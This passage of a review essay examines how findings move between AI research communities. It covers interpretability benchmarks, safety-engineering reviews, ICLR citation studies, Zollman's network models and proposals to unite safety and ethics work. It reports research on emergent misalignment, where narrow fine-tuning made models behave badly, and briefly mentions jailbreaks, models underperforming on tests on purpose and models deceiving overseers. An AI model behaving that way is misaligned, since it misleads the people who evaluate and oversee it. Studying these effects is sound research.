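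The clearest sign of cooperation comes from BlackboxNLP, an NLP workshop. *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic methods, appeared in April 2025. It tests whether a method can find which parts of a model are responsible for a behaviour and where the model represents a particular concept. It cites causal work from 2020 and 2021 as the background to its tests, including one of the 2020 papers on activation patching. Within months, the workshop had built a competition on the benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

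The competition improved on earlier results in both tasks, but only three teams entered the first task and one entered the second. The benchmark and the competition share an author, Aaron Mueller, and Belinkov helped organise the competition. The case therefore shows that people with ties to both groups can bring a tool into an NLP venue quickly, but not that the wider communities have merged. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe found that mechanistic researchers were submitting to general machine learning conferences but still avoiding specialised NLP venues, partly because of an ACL restriction on preprints that has since ended.

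The word "mechanistic" remains ambiguous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines mechanistic methods as those that aim at a causal understanding of a model's internals, which is close to the narrow technical meaning. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses "mechanistic interpretability" both for the whole field and for the stage in which researchers give human-readable explanations of components they have already found, but it specifies which sense applies.

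### AI safety and safety engineering

Engineers were working on safety long before AI safety existed as a field. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that AI safety naturally extends this earlier work, and that people are wrong to associate it mainly with existential risk. They later studied how often safety and ethics papers mention each other.

One review searched two databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". This gave 2,666 papers, and following references from 11 influential works added another 117. Reading these papers left 383 that were motivated by a need for safe AI and weren't limited to one narrow application. The search ended in November 2023.

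Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then mapped which terms appeared together in the titles and abstracts. They found four clusters and compared each with an established field.

| Cluster | Typical concerns | Established counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Motivations | Trust, accountability, effects on people and society | Safety in aviation and medicine |
| Safe reinforcement learning | Keeping an agent within limits in an uncertain environment | Control theory and systems engineering |
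| Supervised learning | Noisy data, outliers, accuracy on new cases | Reliability engineering |
| Adversarial attacks | Inputs designed to fool a model | Cybersecurity |

The clusters support the claim that AI safety research covers much more than existential risk. The most common risk in the 383 papers was noise and outliers, and the least common was "undesirable behavior", the category that includes papers on superintelligence. But the search favours this result because it included the term "robust" and left out forum posts and most preprints, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place.

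The clusters are much weaker evidence that findings moved from safety engineering to AI. The map contains only AI papers, so it doesn't compare the vocabularies of the two fields. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh make those comparisons themselves, by analogy. Even matching vocabularies would not show that one field had learned from the other. A classifier can be robust to mislabelled photographs and a bridge robust to high winds without either designer having read the other's work.

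Evidence that a finding crossed between fields would have to involve a particular method, and some of the 383 papers clearly provide it. A few use a Lyapunov function to prove that a system is safe. This is a quantity that shrinks as a system settles towards a stable state, and engineers have long used it to show that a machine won't run out of control. Anyone who writes such a proof is using the older result, whether or not they cite its source. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also trace the formal verification of AI systems, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, to earlier work on software and hardware.

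The review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh doesn't make clear whether AI researchers missed findings from other parts of safety engineering. They say that AI safety grew out of established practice, but they also recommend "reconnecting" with it, which implies that some of the connection was lost. They don't name a result from aviation or nuclear safety that AI researchers needed and overlooked, and they don't count citations to safety engineering. The case therefore fails the test for a missed finding, but mainly because nobody has looked for one systematically. A useful study would take a technique such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and check whether AI researchers cited, reinvented or did without it.

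### Similar discoveries at ICLR

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, searched 36,113 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025 for papers that made the same discovery independently and found very few. We would expect many such papers if AI communities often missed each other's results.

The study represents each paper by a list of numbers that summarises its influence on later papers in the citation network. It then looks for papers from the same year, with no authors in common, whose lists are nearly the same.

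| Stage | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Same year and similar later influence | 483,809 |
| No shared authors | 482,850 |
| Each paper has at least three citations from other ICLR papers | 334 |
| Both papers belong to an identified topic | 162 |
| Both papers belong to the same topic | 4 |

Huang concludes that simultaneous discovery is much rarer in AI than in physics, and suggests that preprints are one reason, because researchers see a new idea online within weeks and then cite it and build on it instead of discovering it again. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. Of the 80 most similar pairs of papers, 73 contain no citation in either direction, but this isn't strong evidence against the explanation, because the papers in nearly all of the pairs are on different topics and would have little reason to cite each other. Huang offers two other explanations, one of which is that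 papers may look alike because they target the same benchmark.

The study is also poorly suited to finding failed transfers. It confirms a discovery as simultaneous only if the two papers don't cite each other and at least 20% of the papers that cite the less-cited one also cite the other. Suppose a safety researcher and a vision researcher made the same discovery, and 30 later papers cited each of them. At least six of those papers would have to cite both, but if the two communities were complete silos, none would, and the pair would not count. The method therefore works best where communities read each other, and misses the duplicates that silos would produce. The study also covers only citations between ICLR submissions, so it would miss a method that first appeared at ACL or on LessWrong.

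Even the one same-topic pair that passed the test is doubtful, because the two papers don't seem to report the same discovery. One is about learning which measurements matter when a robot fits objects together, and the other introduces a benchmark for safe manipulation with robotic hands.

Huang's data on citations from other fields are better evidence that AI findings can cross quickly. Of the works that cited a sample of ICLR papers within three years, 20.6% were outside core AI research. Most of the sampled papers were chosen because they seemed influential or disruptive, so the share for ordinary papers may differ. The figure also doesn't measure movement between communities within AI.

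### Emergent misalignment: a finding that spread quickly

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They called this emergent misalignment. Other researchers began studying it almost at once.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes several follow-ups from 2025 and 2026. One produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Others studied it in reasoning models and in models that handle images, or connected it to "unlearning", the removal of knowledge from a trained model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites another follow-up, published at ICLR in 2026. Some researchers now treat the effect as a standard test case. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended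 Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that giving a model risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to about 41%, and that steering then lowered it to between 21% and 24%.

This is quick uptake, but it isn't clear how much of it crossed a boundary between research communities. Nanda, who co-wrote the ICLR follow-up, already belonged to the AI safety community. The idea also reached work on image models, but not necessarily a different group of researchers. None of these papers counts the original study's citations by field, so we can't tell from them whether computer security, ethics or NLP researchers adopted the finding as quickly. To find out, one would need to sort the citing papers by their authors' earlier publications and separate those that used the result from those that only mentioned it.

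The follow-ups also show that quick uptake can spread a study's weaknesses. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most later studies still use the original evaluation, whose results depend heavily on a small set of questions and on which model judges the answers. That evaluation can also count a loss of ability as misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues tested eight models with a broader set of measures and found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could misbehave in very different ways.

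In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the original result in GPT-4o but found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible, and developers could often avoid the problem by stopping training earlier. Someone from another field who read only the 2025 paper could easily have concluded that the risk was more general than it is.

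## Theoretical models and the dispute over unifying the fields

Separation between research communities can keep useful findings apart, but it can also stop a misleading result from reaching everyone at once. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson showed that two literatures that don't cite each other can together imply a discovery that neither contains. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman showed that scientists are sometimes more likely to reach the right answer when they hear less about each other's results. Both theoretical results are relevant to the dispute over whether to bring AI safety and AI ethics together, but neither settles it.

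### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In people with Raynaud's syndrome, cold temperatures cut off blood flow to the fingers or toes. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) describe in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* how Swanson came to suggest a treatment. One set of papers reported that a fatty acid in fish oil can make blood less viscous. Another reported abnormally viscous blood in Raynaud's patients. Anyone who had read both could have inferred that fish oil might help, but nobody had published the idea.

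The general pattern is that A affects B, B affects C, and so A may affect C. Swanson looked for cases in which papers on A and papers on C never cited each other and no other paper cited them together. This condition is stricter than a citation silo, since papers in a silo may still cite some outside work.

The inference only produces a hypothesis. Fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or viscous blood might be a result of the disease rather than a cause. A clinical trial, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil and timed how long cold took to stop the blood flow in a finger. After six weeks, the median time in the fish oil group had risen from 31 to 47 minutes. The benefit appeared in primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, but not in the secondary form. Swanson and Smalheiser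 fairly count this as a successful prediction, although the trial was small and did not establish that a change in viscosity caused the benefit.

The paper gives six more examples, all from medicine. In one, Swanson found eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine, and more than a dozen research groups later reported supporting evidence. The paper doesn't report how many promising connections came to nothing, so the examples show that such discoveries exist but not how common they are. In two of the seven cases, both about Alzheimer's disease, the literatures already cited each other and researchers had still missed a particular connection, so more contact between fields would not reveal every connection.

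Merging fields would not be a practical way to search for these connections either. Ten specialties form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of specialties. Swanson and Smalheiser instead wrote software that lists the words two sets of titles share, and left an expert to judge which were worth pursuing. In AI, this method would miss links where the fields use different names for the same idea, as with many of Gehrmann's paired terms for reward models and metrics.

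### Zollman's model, step by step

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) adapts a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Suppose four medical researchers can use an old treatment, whose success rate they know, or a new one that may be better or worse. In each round, every researcher uses the treatment they currently think is better, sees their own result and their contacts' results, and updates their beliefs. Results from the old treatment provide no evidence about the new one.

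In Zollman's example, the new treatment is better. An unfavourable result has probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each unfavourable result multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.4 / 0.6, or two-thirds. Researchers C and D start out favouring the new treatment and try it, and both happen to get unfavourable results. The table shows each researcher's estimate of the probability that the new treatment is better.

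| Researcher | At the start | Treatment tried | Afterwards, if everyone hears everything | Afterwards, if C and D don't hear each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | Old | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | Old | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | New | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | New | 0.46 | 0.56 |

D, for instance, starts with odds of 0.66 / 0.34 = 1.94. Two unfavourable results reduce them to 0.86, which is a probability of 0.46. If all four researchers see every result, they all now prefer the old treatment. Nobody will try the new one again, so no later result can correct the mistake. The chance of getting two unfavourable results in the first round is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

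The last column shows the researchers in a ring in the order A, C, B, D, where each hears only from the two people beside them. C gives up, but D, who knows of only one unfavourable result, carries on. Each favourable result multiplies the odds by 1.5. If D's next three results are favourable, B's estimate rises to 0.59 and B starts using the new treatment too. C then hears from B, and a single favourable result would bring C back. D might instead get more unfavourable results and quit. D has about a 42% chance of persuading B before quitting, whereas the fully connected group cannot recover.

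The ring pays for this in speed, because good news also travels slowly. C hears nothing of D's successes until B joins in.

Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Groups arranged in a ring found the better method most often, and fully connected groups found it fastest. He also tested every possible network of three to six people. The best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist, and sparser networks did better. However, four of the five most reliable six-person networks would have split in two if any one link had been removed, so the ideal group in this model has few links but remains connected.

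In the model, reliability did not depend on how unevenly the links were distributed. So even if only a few authors connect safety and ethics, the model gives no reason to think that this alone leads researchers to wrong answers.

### When the advantage disappears

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings. In Zollman's version, the old method succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, and each researcher made 1,000 attempts per round. Researchers had to work out whether the new method was better, with an expected 501 successes, or worse, with an expected 499, when chance alone typically moves the count by about 16. One researcher's results from a single round were therefore misleading nearly half the time.

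When the new method succeeds 52.5% of the time, only about one batch in twenty is misleading, and the ring had no advantage in groups of ten. Even at 51%, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points.

Larger groups also have less to gain from sparser connections. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group reached the right answer 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%. However, the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. Few fields would accept taking about a hundred times as long to avoid an error rate below 1%.

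Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when the group is small, each batch of data is small and the methods are nearly equally good. They also point out that it would be odd to share less data when data are scarce. Researchers could instead demand more evidence before abandoning a method, or some of them could keep testing the unpopular one. In the four-person example, if D had committed to trying the new treatment ten times regardless of what the others found, everyone could have shared their results without getting stuck. Zollman showed in 2010 that stubborn initial beliefs can preserve a useful range of opinion.

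This reply limits Zollman's result but does not refute it. In the reruns of his model, sparsely connected groups were never less accurate than more connected ones, and Rosenstock and colleagues mention two experiments with people that found some evidence of a similar effect.

### How well the model fits AI research

Parts of AI safety resemble the hard cases. Silva found very few conference papers on topics such as control and scheming, so few teams may be working on any one of these questions. Experiments that require training a large model are also expensive to repeat. A group this small could easily be wrong to give up on a method after two discouraging papers.

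In much of AI research, by contrast, authors usually compare a new method with older ones on the same benchmark, so they keep producing evidence about both, whichever they favour. Many experiments are cheap to rerun, and thousands of researchers can read the results online within days. Co-authorship links are therefore a poor guide to which researchers know about which results.

The model also assumes that everyone is trying to answer the same question. That may be true of two teams choosing between interpretability methods, but safety and ethics researchers mostly work on different problems. If every safety researcher wrongly gave up on a way of controlling AI systems, ethics researchers would not still be working on it. Zollman's result supports having several semi-independent teams on each problem, but gives little support to a division between fields.

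Finally, the researchers in the model report honestly, trust every result they hear and have no wish to fit in. Rosenstock and colleagues describe a related model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some participants try to sway the others towards a fixed view, and better-connected groups do better. That matters in AI, where companies fund and publish research on their own products. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) models researchers who prefer to act like their neighbours, which can lead to a lasting split in both belief and behaviour. If people in AI also follow their own community's habits, separation could preserve errors as well as good ideas.

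Swanson's and Zollman's results conflict less than they seem to. Swanson's problem arises when two literatures have no contact, but the networks that perform best in Zollman's model always include some contact. Neither result implies that researchers should merge their fields or keep them fully apart.

### Proposals for joint work

Roytburg and Miller, whose study found that most co-authorship links stay within safety or ethics, want the fields to integrate. Their best argument is that each community gives governments an incomplete account of what makes AI acceptable. They say that international reports on AI safety concentrate on technical control and catastrophe and largely neglect bias, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics give detailed guidance on fairness but fewer technical solutions and nothing on long-term catastrophic risk. A government that relied on only one would overlook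 problems the other field had studied for years.

One of their three proposals is shared benchmarks, such as a test that requires a model to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its restrictions) and treat demographic groups fairly. A developer who made a model refuse more requests would then find out whether it had started refusing some groups more than others. But somebody has to decide how much unfairness and how many successful jailbreaks are acceptable, and a single pass mark could hide that judgement. Reporting the two results separately would avoid this.

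They also propose joint conference tracks, workshops and doctoral events where technical and social scientists would have to write papers together, with review panels that include both sides. They note that even the conference where they presented this work, which has both safety and ethics in its name, tends to separate the topics in its call for papers.

The co-authorship requirement might not bring in anyone from AI safety, because a computer scientist and a sociologist who both study fairness would satisfy it. Using two further models, Zollman (2012) found in *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus* that more contact between people who disagree can bring them closer to agreement and to the truth, but doesn't always do so.

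The third proposal is to combine methods. Interpretability tools from safety research could help ethics researchers audit a model's inner workings. Participatory design, in which the people affected by a system help shape it, could help safety researchers decide which human values the system should follow. This proposal seems the easiest of the three to defend, because a team can try it on one problem without any new institution. It also fits Swanson's example best, since the gain comes from combining two things that already exist.

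### The case for separate reviewers

Jha and colleagues call these proposals premature. They argue that progress towards one of their three meanings of "alignment" can set back another. If so, a shared benchmark could reward a change that one field considers dangerous.

One of their examples is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Developers might reduce it by giving a model better access to facts, so that it can contradict a user who believes a pseudoscientific theory. This raises the same worry about a takeover as reducing hallucination does. People concerned about concentrated power might object to letting a company's product overrule users' beliefs. But a model that never challenged anyone would leave harmful misconceptions in place.

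The case for separate reviewer pools rests mainly on expertise. A specialist in demographic bias may be unable to judge an experiment on whether a model deliberately underperforms in tests. The fields also have different standards of evidence. Researchers who study AI takeover have to speculate about systems that don't exist yet, while some ethics researchers rely on social theories that many engineers would not accept. A mixed panel could therefore give every paper at least one reviewer who rejects its basic assumptions.

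The argument is weakest where it infers that aims are incompatible because they sometimes conflict. Jha and colleagues compare the three ideals to "red all over" and "green all over", which nothing can be at once. But a car can be both fast and safe, even though some changes improve one and worsen the other. Designers need to know where the conflicts are, and that takes people who understand both aims.

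Jha and colleagues accept that some projects, such as filtering training data and having outsiders evaluate models, serve several aims. But they say that anyone who claims the aims are broadly complementary needs to argue for it, and that they have found no such argument in the published literature. Claims of conflict must meet the same standard, and they haven't measured whether the aims conflict. They do suggest useful experiments, such as testing whether methods that reduce hallucination also improve the abilities a model would need to deceive its overseers. Running that experiment well would require knowledge of both literatures, which is a reason for some joint work.

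Separate reviewer pools would also suit specialised papers on bias or deception better than papers that try to measure a trade-off between the two. A trade-off paper would have no obvious pool, and reviewers from only one field might miss many of its mistakes. A conference could use specialist pools for most submissions and mixed panels for those that make claims about both fields.

### Whether there are two camps

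Bristow and colleagues question the premise that the dispute has two camps. People disagree about how soon AI will do most work, whether companies should release their models openly, and how much power developers have over the technology's direction, among other things. Many hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. Neither camp represents the concerns of open-source developers, security professionals, people who want to speed AI up, or researchers from poorer countries. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) divides even the ethics side into several kinds of work with different goals.

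If journalists and researchers keep describing two hostile camps, people may feel they have to join one, and the description could become true. Bristow and colleagues recommend "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with the other side or criticise their own, such as a safety researcher who objects when colleagues dismiss algorithmic discrimination. They also recommend joint projects, empirical tests of disputed claims, institutions with separate teams for separate concerns, and more public involvement in decisions about AI. Although they reject the idea of two camps, they support much of what Roytburg and Miller want.

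People with varied opinions can still form separate networks, just as political parties exist even though voters hold mixed views. A researcher could worry equally about discrimination and catastrophe and still write papers only with people from one community. Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that the groups differ in values, academic background and how likely they think uncontrollable AI is, and that in many cases the groups have had no substantive interaction. The best way to compare the two accounts would be to survey authors' views and check whether those views predict who works with whom.

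Bristow and colleagues' evidence is also hard to check. They drew heavily on news articles, blogs and social media to describe the conflict, and withheld some references because the subject is sensitive. They may be right that most people would welcome bridge-building, but they do not support this with a survey.

Some critics object to the idea of a split for a different reason. The linguist Emily Bender, in a 2023 post that OODA Loop republished, called talk of a "schism" between safety and ethics ahistorical. The two fields have different origins, so bringing them together would mean building a new community rather than repairing an old one. According to Bristow and colleagues, some ethics researchers also want safety researchers to admit, before any merger, that talk of human extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. A joint conference would not resolve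 that disagreement, but it might give people a place to discuss it.

### What would show that unification works

None of these three papers provides evidence that a joint venue, a shared benchmark or a mixed review panel has changed who writes with whom or who cites whom. Roytburg and Miller make no before-and-after comparison, and Bristow and colleagues list many joint projects without measuring their effects. The BlackboxNLP competition, which brought a mechanistic benchmark into an NLP workshop, would be a natural case to study.

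People who apply to a joint workshop are probably already interested in the other field, so comparing applicants whom the organisers narrowly accepted with those they narrowly rejected would measure the workshop's effect better than comparing attendees before and after. Suppose 4% of each group's references went to the other field beforehand, and two years later the share was 7% for those accepted and 6% for those rejected. The estimated effect would be one percentage point, whereas the before-and-after comparison would give three. The count would also have to leave out papers written for the workshop itself, since a rule requiring joint authorship creates links between fields even if nobody's later work changes.
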